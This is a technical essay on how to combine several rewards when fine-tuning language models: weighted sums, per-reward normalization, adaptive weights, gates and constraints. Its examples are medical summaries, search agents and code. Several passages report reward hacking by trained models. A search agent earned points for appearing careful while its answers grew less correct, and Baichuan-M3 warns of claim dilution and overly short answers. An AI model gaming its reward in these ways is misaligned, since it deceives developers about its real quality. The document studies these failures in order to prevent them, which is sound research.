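*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a direct reply to Silver and his coauthors. It argues, in part, that a system with a single objective can explain a bad decision only by reporting that the decision had the highest expected reward. If the objectives stay separate, people can see which trade-off went wrong and what a different one would have produced. The engineers who set the weights are also unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers, and may not be the ones responsible for the result.

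Defenders of a single score can answer that developers could store every component and combine them only to make the decision, much as website companies do. This isn't possible with a learned preference model, or with a judge model that gives one overall rating, because neither produces separate components.

Vamplew and his coauthors also want systems to adapt when priorities change. They propose computing a set of policies, one for each way of valuing the objectives, then selecting the policy that fits current priorities and reviewing the results. Selecting a policy still requires ranking the options, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on whether to set priorities before or after training. If the weights are fixed before training, changing them requires training again, while a ready-made set of policies lets people switch at once. For a large language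 model, though, producing the whole set could take a lot of compute.

### Rare and severe errors

Weights that suit typical outputs can be badly wrong for a rare, severe error. Suppose the summarizer gives a wrong drug dose in one of every 1,000 summaries. If each summary contains twenty claims, those errors lower average faithfulness by 0.00005 and the total score by 0.00002. Including one additional important fact in one of every 1,000 summaries would offset that loss.

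The natural reply is to give wrong doses their own term in the score. If developers judge one wrong dose to be as bad as 1,000 omitted facts, and each omitted fact lowers the score by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, the penalty for a wrong dose should be 20. Doubling the error rate would then lower the average score by 0.02, as much as a 5-point fall in coverage. This works for a release decision, provided the testers check enough summaries to measure such a low rate.

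It works less well in training with GRPO. If wrong doses are spread evenly, about 98% of groups of 16 answers contain none, and the penalty has no effect on them. When one answer in a group contains a wrong dose, the penalty inflates the group's standard deviation, which GRPO divides by. The push against the bad answer therefore can't exceed √15, or about 3.9, so a penalty of 2,000 has almost the same effect on it as a penalty of 20. Even with a penalty of 20, a gap of 0.2 between two of the other answers changes their relative push by only about 0.04. Developers could train more on prompts that involve doses, but training still wouldn't apply the 1,000-to-1 exchange rate they chose.

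### What a weighted sum cannot select

Some balanced outputs also can't be selected by a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a model can give three outputs, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two qualities. If the first quality has weight w and the second 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third output never has the highest total. Rating each output by the lower of its two scores does select the third, which gets 0.45 while the others get 0.

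Vamplew and colleagues raise this as a limit of linear weights, but it matters less if only averages over many outputs count. A model that gives the first output half the time and the second the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the third on both qualities. More generally, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that if a system can choose at random, each policy whose averages can't all be improved at once has some weighted sum that favors it. Language models do choose at random when they generate text.

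Whether averages are enough depends on the use. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey, distinguishes the value of the average outcome from the average value of each outcome. With the worst component as the measure of value, the two disagree:

| | Average scores | Worst of the averages | Average of each output's worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
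| Always (0.45, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A patient who reads one answer doesn't benefit from the strengths of someone else's answer, so the last column is the relevant one. For a company that uses thousands of summaries to spot broad trends, the averages may be all that matters.

Even then, a weighted sum may not produce the even mixture. At equal weights, every mixture of the first two outputs has the same total of 0.5, so training can settle on the first output alone. If the weights change slightly, one of the two outputs alone scores higher than any mixture. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes the same difficulty in problems with constraints, where even the right conversion factors leave many tied solutions, some of which may not solve the original problem.

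A defender of single scores can use an answer's lowest component score as its overall score, since that is still one number per answer. But this rule also sets how qualities trade off against each other, and it does so strangely, because improving anything except the weakest quality doesn't raise the score. For example, an answer that scores 0.45 on both of two qualities beats one that scores 0.44 on the first and 1 on the second.

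### Stating the rates and measuring the harm

The case for a single score depends on someone being able to say how much each type of error should count against the others before seeing the results. Afterward, it is too easy to find weights that justify whatever happened. In the summarizer example, the change passes with any faithfulness weight below 1.0 and fails with any weight above it.

Published methods often don't address which errors do more harm. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) assumes that the weights are known. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) divides each reward by how much it varies in a sample of the training data, then doubles the weight of the topic reward, a factor chosen for its performance on development data. The division is a sensible way to stop one reward from dominating,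 but neither step is based on how much harm each error does.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) suggests a reward whose weights don't have to be right the first time. It combines real-world signals, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for a fitness goal, into one number and adapts as users report how satisfied they are. This could work well where users can tell that something is wrong. But a person who reads a summary instead of the source usually can't spot an unsupported claim, so their satisfaction won't correct the weight given to such claims.

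The measures must also track real harm, because no weight can fix a measure that improves as harm increases. Kohavi and Longbotham warn against judging a search engine by its short-term market share, since worse results make people search more often. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, call for a criterion that people believe has a causal effect on long-term objectives. A website can check this belief by seeing whether its users come back. The developers of a summarizer seldom find out that a reader acted on a wrong date or dose, so they need other evidence that a higher score means less harm.

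## The case for splitting the reward and rebalancing its parts

If the weights penalize an invented fact and a missing fact equally, a training method that receives only the total can't distinguish between the two errors. Supporters of splitting the reward want the method to receive each component separately and give more influence to whichever falls behind. A component can improve for a while and then decline under the same reward, and weights fixed before training can't adjust to that change.

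### A separate reward for each kind of error

An early version of the idea used human feedback. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained a small model to write answers of several sentences from passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked the errors in sample answers, and the researchers trained a reward model for each of three kinds:

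- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, scored for each part of a sentence
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, scored for each sentence
- missing information, scored once for the whole answer

The first two reward models give each segment +1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one. Training applies each reward where the segment ends, so a false second sentence lowers the reward right after that sentence, not just at the end of the answer. The three rewards still need to be weighted, and the weights used were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

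For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model on a single score learned from annotators' overall preferences. Each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question to collect.

| | Before training | Single preference score | Three separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments without irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | 51.3% | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Sentences without factual errors | 74.9% | 78.1% | 81.6% |
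| Completeness score (no fixed scale) | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Training on the single score caused a category regression, making answers more factual and more complete but less relevant. Training on separate rewards avoided the regression but didn't make answers more relevant. These results come from the reward models used in training, which favors the split method, but annotators who checked 200 questions also found that only the single score had made irrelevance worse. For overall quality, they preferred the split method's answer 30.5% of the time and the single-score method's answer 24.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

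The factuality reward rose throughout training. The relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness reward fell at first and then rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that relevance and completeness compete, because a complete answer is likely to include some material the reader doesn't need.

They also repeated the training with one reward removed. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. Its answers were 76% longer than with all three rewards, and the share of relevant segments fell from 52% to 25%. Without the factuality reward, the model answered briefly and ignored the passages, and the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 74% before training to 64%. Splitting the reward therefore limited only the types of error that had their own reward.

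Even with all three in place, the results depended heavily on their weights. Cutting the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the share of sentences without factual errors from 76% to 86% but lowered the share of relevant segments from 64% to 43%. Splitting the reward lets developers see this tradeoff, but they still have to decide how to balance relevance against factual accuracy.

### Normalizing each reward before adding

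GRPO normally adds the rewards, then compares the totals within a group. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) argue in *GDPO* that this order discards information. Suppose a prompt has two answers, each scored on two rewards worth 0 or 1. In one case, the worse answer earns neither reward and the better answer earns one. In another, the worse answer still earns neither, but the better answer earns both.

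| Totals | Push under GRPO | Push under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

GRPO gives the same pushes in both cases because it divides by the standard deviation of the totals, which doubles when the gap doubles. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, changes the order:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
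2. Multiply each result by that reward's weight and add them up.
3. Normalize these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

For category regressions, the first step matters most, because it removes the extra influence that a reward gets from varying more. In the earlier example with two types of medical answer, completeness differed by 0.4 and accuracy by 0.2, so equal weights made accuracy fall. If half the group is of each type, GDPO makes the two gaps equal. The thorough answers get +1 for completeness and −1 for accuracy, and the careful ones get the reverse, so with equal weights accuracy stays the same. Accuracy would rise if it had more than half the weight, whereas before it needed more than two-thirds.

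Separate normalization also helps with the rare wrong drug dose. Under GRPO, a large penalty for one answer makes the differences among the others almost irrelevant. GDPO keeps those differences because it doesn't divide the other rewards by the spread of the penalty. But the size of the penalty still has no effect, and a group with no wrong doses still gives the model no information about them.

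Some distinctions remain lost. Suppose three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so that every total is 1. Liu and colleagues give this as a case where GDPO provides a signal and GRPO doesn't. Each reward does produce non-zero pushes, but with equal weights they add up to zero. (That is arguably the right result, since equal weights give no reason to prefer any of the three.)

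Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on calling software tools, mathematics and code, and GDPO did better on all three. In five runs of a small model on tool calling, models trained with GDPO scored higher on both correct calls and correct format. On AIME, a mathematics competition, models trained to be both accurate and brief were up to 6.3% more accurate with GDPO, and more of their responses stayed short. In the mathematics runs, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO.

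They also report that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often optimizes for the easy one whatever the weights are. Their remedy is a kind of gate that withholds the easy reward until the hard one reaches a threshold.

Other papers have adopted the approach. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train a search agent. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which describes a system that suggests follow-up edits to images, normalizes five rewards separately and adjusts two of their weights during training.

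Giving every reward the same spread can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose one search attempt earns 0.5 more than another for answer quality but has a cost penalty that is 0.05 larger. Under a plain sum, the better attempt scores 0.45 higher. If each reward is normalized separately, the two differences cancel. The same happens if the small difference is just noise from a judge model. Developers can give cost a low weight, but then they have to choose weights again.

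Something like this may have happened with a search agent described in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026). Verma reports four attempts to normalize rewards separately. The first attempt used five rewards: answer quality, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and the number of actions. None of the four did better than a single reward that gave credit for good search behavior only when the answer was correct. Verma thinks this is because good searches also cost more, so the separate rewards partly canceled each other and diluted the signal for correctness.

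This is weak evidence against GDPO itself, because Verma's method is a separate design with the same initials. One of the four versions crashed, another ran out of memory, and the book gives no score for the first. Still, the diagnosis fits the arithmetic, and published papers seldom describe failed runs in this much detail.

### Raising the weight of whatever lags

GDPO puts the rewards on a common scale but doesn't change their weights. Other methods change the weights during training. *DORB* (2020) chose which metric to train on at each stage using a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which of several options works best.

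Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, start from the idea that a model's weakest metric limits its overall usefulness. Their method standardizes each metric, tracks its average and recalculates the weights every few steps. In one version, a metric's weight is proportional to

preset importance / (average standardized score + 1 + exploration bonus)

The bonus is larger for metrics that the algorithm has sampled less often. Without the bonus, two equally important metrics with average scores of 0.5 and −0.5 have denominators of 1.5 and 0.5, so the weaker one gets 75% of the weight. A second version gives more weight to metrics whose scores have been rising, because they seem to have room to improve. A metric that is low and stuck can therefore get more weight under the first version than under the second.

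Chen and colleagues tested both versions on answers with citations, which they scored for fluency, correctness and citation quality. The results below compare the first version against equal weights on two Meta models, each tested on a different set of questions.

| | Fluency | Correctness | Citations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, equal weights | 25.0 | 50.2 | 71.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3, rebalanced | 27.9 | 51.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
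| Llama 2, equal weights | 49.8 | 18.3 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Llama 2, rebalanced | 45.9 | 19.0 | 30.0 | 31.7 |

With Llama 3, the weakest metric improved and the strongest declined, roughly as intended. Llama 2 lost almost four points of fluency and gained less than one point on each of the other metrics. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much a point of correctness is worth, and the method provides no way to determine that.

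A low score is also a late warning, because the component has already fallen behind. Lu and Jiang use an earlier one, based on their covariance law. Their method, COVER, repeats three steps:

1. For each prompt, measure the covariance between a component's reward and the push that training gives each answer.
2. Average this over the batch and smooth it over recent batches.
3. If the result is below a target, multiply the component's weight by exp(rate × shortfall). Otherwise, leave the weight alone.

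A component's weight can rise but never fall, although its share of the total shrinks when another component's weight grows. The calculation adds almost no computing time.

Lu and Jiang tried several accuracy targets on MATH-500 with the small base version of Qwen2.5. Each row of the table averages three runs.

| Accuracy target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Length (tokens) |
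|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The highest target cut the drop in accuracy by about a third, and response length grew by more than half. But the covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.20 or more, and COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. With those targets, COVER worked more like a schedule of increases than a warning system. Lu and Jiang had also chosen accuracy in advance as the component to protect.

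The timing of the weight increases may matter as well as their size. On IFEval, COVER scored 0.71 for instruction compliance. Fixing each weight at its average from the COVER runs gave 0.68, although the proxy for helpfulness was slightly higher.

COVER worked less well elsewhere. In the coding runs it slowed the decline, and the pass rate fell from 0.57 to 0.48 instead of 0.42, again with some loss of conciseness. In the summarization runs, coverage fell from about 0.24 to 0.05 with or without COVER, as summaries shrank to about four tokens. Coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, before the weight had risen much.

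The best target also depended on the model. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a target of 0.10 cut the drop in accuracy from 0.36 to 0.19. A target of 0.40, the best for the small model, increased the drop to 0.49. When Lu and Jiang switched to GRPO, COVER did about as well as the plain sum on all three small models they tried.

### Nine other ways to combine rewards

The 30 MATH-500 runs described earlier compared COVER with nine existing methods. Five combine the rewards, and four combine each reward's gradients. On the base version of Qwen2.5, Tchebycheff and Lagrangian finished with slightly higher accuracy than COVER (0.44 against 0.42), but their responses were three to four times as long. MGDA's accuracy fell 0.42 from its peak. On the small Qwen3 model, only the plain sum showed interference.

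The methods ranked very differently on IFEval. The table gives each method's final scores, averaged over three runs. Helpfulness again means only word count.

| Method | How it balances the rewards | Helpfulness | Compliance | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | equal, fixed weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic | weights that adapt during training | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| COVER | more weight when covariance is low | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
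| Lagrangian | more weight when a reward misses its limit | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Tchebycheff | emphasis on the reward furthest from its ideal | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| PAMA | a compromise calculated from the rewards | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | a compromise calculated from the gradients | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | gradients of balanced size | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Nash-MTL | a bargaining solution among the rewards | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
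| FAMO | similar rates of improvement | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Tchebycheff did well on mathematics but here reduced the model's responses to a single token. The plain sum lost accuracy on mathematics but was among the most balanced methods on IFEval. A developer who relied on only one of these experiments could easily have chosen a bad method for the other task, so it would be wise to test several methods on the intended task, including the plain sum.

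### Training on one category at a time

Medical rubrics make rebalancing harder because the criteria change from one question to the next, leaving no fixed list of rewards to track. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by grouping HealthBench's criteria under the benchmark's five axes. Each stage of training rewards answers only for the criteria they meet on one axis, and the next stage uses another, so the method never has to combine the five axes.

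The researchers trained on 4,000 of HealthBench's conversations and tested on the other 1,000, averaging five runs for each model.

| Qwen3 model | Score with combined reward | Score with alternating | Seconds per step, combined | Seconds per step, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 | 90 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 | 120 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 | 140 |
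| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 | 180 |

The gains are small but appear at every size, and each step takes about half the time because the judge model reads a shorter rubric. Lan and colleagues attribute the higher scores to lower variance, since averaging five partly independent rewards smooths out their differences. The combined reward did vary less between answers (0.10) than any single axis (0.16 to 0.20). But this explanation is doubtful because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a smaller spread doesn't by itself weaken the updates.

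The bigger problem is that these results are overall scores, which can hide regressions. A model could lose accuracy while training on communication quality and still finish with a higher total. The order in which the model trained on the axes affected the results, so what it learns in one stage evidently interacts with what it learns in the others.

Lan and colleagues also tried choosing the order automatically. Before each stage, they trained a trial copy of the model on each axis, using part of the data, and continued with the axis whose copy scored best. With 30% of the data in each trial, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.712 to 0.746. Training took about 30% longer, and the trials used one and a half times as much GPU time as a normal run. The model still trained on each axis exactly three times in 15 stages, so the improvement came from the order, not from extra training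 on any one axis.

Splitting the rubric doesn't make the grades more reliable. A 4-billion-parameter judge that supplied the rewards gave the trained model 0.84, but a 32-billion-parameter judge gave it 0.66.

### Which rewards help each other

*CellRFT* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of how rewards interact. It fine-tunes a model that predicts how gene activity changes when scientists disable a gene. This is a diffusion model, not a language model, but its training resembles GRPO. The 11 metrics used as rewards fall into three categories: the cells' overall response, the identification of affected genes, and the ability to tell one intervention from another.

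They first trained with each metric alone as the reward and measured all 11. Every reward improved its own metric, but most made others worse. Rewarding the overlap between the predicted and actual affected genes improved all 11.

Training on affected genes alone made the model worse at telling interventions apart, and training only on telling interventions apart reduced the share of affected genes it found. Training on both improved all 11 metrics, which no other pair of categories did. Training on all three categories also improved every metric and gave the largest average gain.

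That last result is some evidence against the view that training must keep the rewards separate, because the method averages them into one number. The separate measurements were useful mainly for deciding what to include in that number. The method averages within each category first and then across the three categories, so a category with seven metrics counts no more than a category with one. This produced a larger average gain than a plain mean of all 11 metrics (6.5 versus 5.9, with scores multiplied by 100).

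Without that care, training can improve one metric while worsening another. With only four metrics as rewards, chosen to represent the rest, the share of affected genes that the model found rose from 38% to 83%. But precision fell below its level before training, even though it was also rewarded, apparently because the model was labeling far more genes as affected. Dropping the reward for finding affected genes and training on the other three improved 10 of the 11 metrics.

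A combination of reward parts that worked well for one model did not suit another. On a version of the model that had already had extra training, the full reward improved nine of 13 reported metrics and worsened four. Three of those four were the measures of how well the model told interventions apart, and the reward included all three.

The fourth was a measure of prediction error that Yan and colleagues had left out of the reward but kept tracking. That is how they noticed that it got slightly worse on this model, though it had improved on the first one. None of the methods for splitting or rebalancing could have reacted to that change, because they adjust only the rewards they are given.

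## The case for limits that other gains cannot offset

Weights and rebalancing both let a large enough gain in one quality offset a loss in another. Many people reject that trade for some errors, and think that no amount of fluency should make up for a wrong drug dose, or any amount of speed for a program that gives wrong results. A reward can rule out such trades in three ways, which differ in strictness.

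### Gates, products and constraints

A gate withholds reward from any answer that fails a check:

reward = quality if the answer passes, otherwise 0

*KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple version of such a limit for chatbots that play characters. The reward is the lowest of three pass/fail scores, for format, length and diversity, so a response that fails any of them gets zero.

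A multiplicative reward is less strict:

reward = quality × accuracy

A completely inaccurate answer still gets zero. Otherwise, a percentage gain in either accuracy or quality can offset a percentage loss in the other. For example, an 11% rise in quality makes up for a 10% fall in accuracy.

A constraint limits an average over many answers. Training tries to raise average quality while keeping the error rate at or below a limit. The usual way to enforce this is with an adjustable penalty called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ (the Greek letter lambda):

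score = quality − λ × (error rate − limit)

new λ = old λ + step × (measured error rate − limit), but never below 0

λ sets how heavily each error is penalized. It rises when the model's error rate is above the limit and falls when the rate is below it. With a limit of 2% and a step of 10, a batch with 5% errors raises λ by 0.3, and a batch with 1% errors lowers it by 0.1. The model still trains on a weighted sum at each step, but people choose only the limit, and the updates determine the weight.

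Here is how the three compare on answers about drug doses. The last column leaves out λ × limit, which is the same for every answer.

| Answer | Quality | Doses correct | Equal-weight average | Gate | Product | Penalty, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, one dose in five wrong | 0.9 | 80% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Plain, every dose right | 0.6 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Perfectly written, every dose wrong | 1.0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

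The polished answer with a wrong dose wins under both the average and the product. It loses under the penalty only if λ is above 1.5. Only the gate withholds reward from every answer with a wrong dose. A constraint allows some wrong doses as long as their average rate stays within the limit, so it is more realistic for errors that no model avoids completely.

### Early work on constraints

An early study, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), found that constraints can be useful as ceilings. The researchers trained the small model GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. Instead of using human ratings, they averaged several other measures of wording and variety.

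When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell, even though the reward kept rising. They call the turning point a proxy point. Raising the reward past that point is reward hacking and no longer makes replies better. Because the two rewards are correlated, their proxy points also depend on each other. The best combination of levels therefore differed from the levels that were best for each reward separately, and it worked better as the target.

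In their most successful method, the main training objective is to keep the model close to its original behavior rather than to maximize reward, and the constraints require each reward to equal its proxy point. The multipliers can be negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots. The method beat fixed weights when each had ten preliminary runs for tuning, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse final results. Finding the right thresholds also requires some access to the true measure of quality, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

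*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a constraint to limit harm. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled each response safe or unsafe. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that gives harmful responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores.

The original goal was a cost of zero or less for every response. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so the method limits the average cost instead, with a setting d that controls how strict the limit is. This is a significant concession, because a very safe response with a cost of −10 can cancel a harmful one with a cost of +10. The constraint therefore does not limit the share of responses that are harmful.

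Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. Each round added new data, and the later rounds included prompts written to provoke harmful responses, so the constraint can't take all the credit. A better test compared the adjustable penalty with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the adjustable penalty. (Seven weights is a coarse search over that range, and a better one may lie between them.)

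Later work has tried to strengthen the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will stay within its limit, and adds a probabilistic one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of their average.

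### A hallucination penalty that depends on the task score

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, starts from a problem with the model's predecessor. Once that model met the common rubric criteria, it went after the remaining points by adding rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of false claims. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the share of claims that fail a fact check. The team warns that this invites two kinds of reward hacking:

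- Dilution: the model adds true but unimportant statements, which lowers the share of false claims without correcting any of them.
- Excessive caution: the model writes shorter answers to avoid the penalty, and loses useful content and reasoning.

To prevent dilution, the reward groups claims that mean the same thing and gives more weight to those closest to the content of the answer. To prevent excessive caution, it makes the strength of the penalty depend on the task reward, which is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1:

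reward = task reward − strength × weighted share of refuted or uncertain claims

strength = σ(10 × (task reward − 0.85) / 0.2)

The sigmoid function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The penalty's strength is about 0.01 when the task reward is 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.99 at 0.95. This is nearly the reverse of an accuracy gate, because poor answers receive almost no penalty. The aim is to let the model learn to answer well before penalizing it for false claims. Even at full strength, the penalty is only subtracted, so a large enough gain in the task reward can still offset more false claims.

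The results are still good. The final model scored 65.1 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for a version trained without the fact-checking reward, but it had fewer refuted claims (2.45%, down from 4.68%) and fewer uncertain ones (2.07%, down from 3.64%). In a separate comparison, the team's version scored about 0.665 on the task, compared with 0.68 with no penalty. A fixed penalty reduced false claims about as much but lowered the task score much more. But the team's version differed from the fixed penalty in both its claim weighting and its variable strength, so the comparison doesn't show which one helped.

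For interviews with simulated patients, *Baichuan-M3* uses a multiplicative penalty. Each exchange gets the reward for the whole interview multiplied by a factor, such as 0.1 for a repeated question or 0.9 for stiff phrasing. If an exchange has several faults, only the worst one counts. Training then compares the result with the mean and standard deviation of the group's unpenalized rewards.

Suppose a group of interviews has a mean reward of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and one interview earns 0.8. Within that interview, the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an exchange, is +1 for an ordinary exchange, +0.2 for a stiffly worded one and −6.2 for a repeated question. GRPO with groups of 16 normally limits the size of the advantage to about 3.9, but leaving the penalties out of the standard deviation removes that limit. In the team's test, penalizing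 individual exchanges this way reduced repetition and kept the questioning coherent, while penalizing the whole interview made the questioning disjointed.

### Rewarding speed only in correct programs

*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of strict and soft forms. It covers models trained to write programs that are fast as well as correct. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last two columns count only correct programs that rank among the fastest 50% or 30% of human solutions.

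| Reward | Correct | Correct, fastest 50% | Correct, fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Strict gate: reward only if correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Correctness gate, then a pass/fail speed reward | 47.6% | 29.8% | 17.8% |
| Correctness gate, then a continuous speed reward | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
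| Speed only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the correctness and speed rewards together lowered correctness by 11 points, because fast programs that gave wrong results were still rewarded for their speed. Correctness barely changed with any of the gates. The continuous speed reward was the least effective of the gated versions, probably because it passes on more of the timing measurements' noise to the model.

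The strict gate gives a slow but correct program the same reward as a wrong one, a drawback that this table does not show. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 55.7% of programs were correct under the strict gate, compared with 59.6% under a correctness gate with a few levels of speed reward. However, the strict gate produced more fast programs, 39.6% against 36.3% at the 50% cutoff. With another model of the same size, correctness was about equal under the two gates.

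### One practitioner's search agent

Verma's search agent, one practitioner's project with a 4-billion-parameter model, shows why someone might switch from a summed reward to a gated one. The original reward was a weighted sum of an F1 score for the answer, a reward for grounding, and penalties for wasteful or faulty searches.

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, grounding reached about 88%, and the agent cut its searches to about one per question, while the share of answers exactly matching the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent could earn points for looking careful and searching less whether or not its answer was right, and those points were easier to get than points for correct answers. Training collapsed at step 1,302, and doubling the length limit didn't prevent another collapse at step 1,416.

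Verma then replaced the sum with

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × behavior score

The behavior score combines grounding with the penalties, and it is multiplied by 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. According to Verma, the hacking stopped. Unlike a yes-or-no gate, a smooth multiplier also gives partly correct answers some credit for good behavior.

This gate still lets good behavior offset a less accurate answer. If the behavior score can reach 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.6 and perfect behavior earns 0.99, more than the 0.9 for an answer with an F1 of 0.9 and a behavior score of zero. The gate also cancels behavior penalties when the answer is wrong, so making twenty wasteful searches before a wrong answer does not lower the reward.

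The numbers may be unreliable. Two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't been able to reconcile them, and the gap is larger than the drop that motivated the gate.

### When no answer passes

Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails a strict gate. If 5% of answers pass, about 44% of groups of 16 contain no passing answer. Chambon and colleagues report that around 40–50% of groups could have identical rewards early in training, mostly because every answer had failed. They stopped some runs after 5,000 steps because the time limits were so tight. At that point, 31% to 36% of programs were correct, compared with 41% to 43% in similar runs with looser requirements.

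One response is to sample more answers, since raising the number per group from 16 to 32 cuts the share of groups with no passing answer from 44% to 19%. Verma recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems. Developers can also use a constraint, which still lets the model learn from quality differences when every answer contains an error. Until λ has risen far enough, however, the model may learn to improve its answers in other ways while still making the error.

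### Limits that become targets

A gate gives no reward for passing by a wide margin, and a constraint stops penalizing errors once the rate is safely under the limit, so both encourage the model to settle close to the limit. Suppose a model gives wrong doses in 0.5% of answers and its developers set a limit of 2%. Training can then quadruple the error rate without breaking the constraint, which is the kind of worsening in one error type that the limit was supposed to prevent. Developers can avoid this by setting the limit no higher than the current rate, preferably with some margin for measurement error.

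Baichuan's variable penalty has a similar weakness on the other side of its threshold. If 20% of an answer's weighted claims fail the fact check, raising its task reward from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers its total from about 0.78 to about 0.72, because the penalty grows by more than the task reward does. The formula can produce this effect whenever more than 8% of the weighted claims fail. For comparison, 8.3% of claims were refuted or uncertain in the version trained without the fact-checking reward.

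### Faulty checkers and conflicting limits

A gate's usefulness depends on how accurate its check is. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a flawless answer with twenty claims fails a strict gate about a third of the time, while one with five claims fails about 10% of the time. The gate then favors short answers even when longer ones are just as accurate. Checkers can also let false claims through. Baichuan's fact checker saves time by reusing earlier verdicts on similar claims, and it can treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same. Its claim extractor also finds only 72.8% of the claims that a larger model finds. These errors are a good argument for using softer penalties when the checker is unreliable, and hard gates mainly when the check is close to certain, as with running a program's tests.

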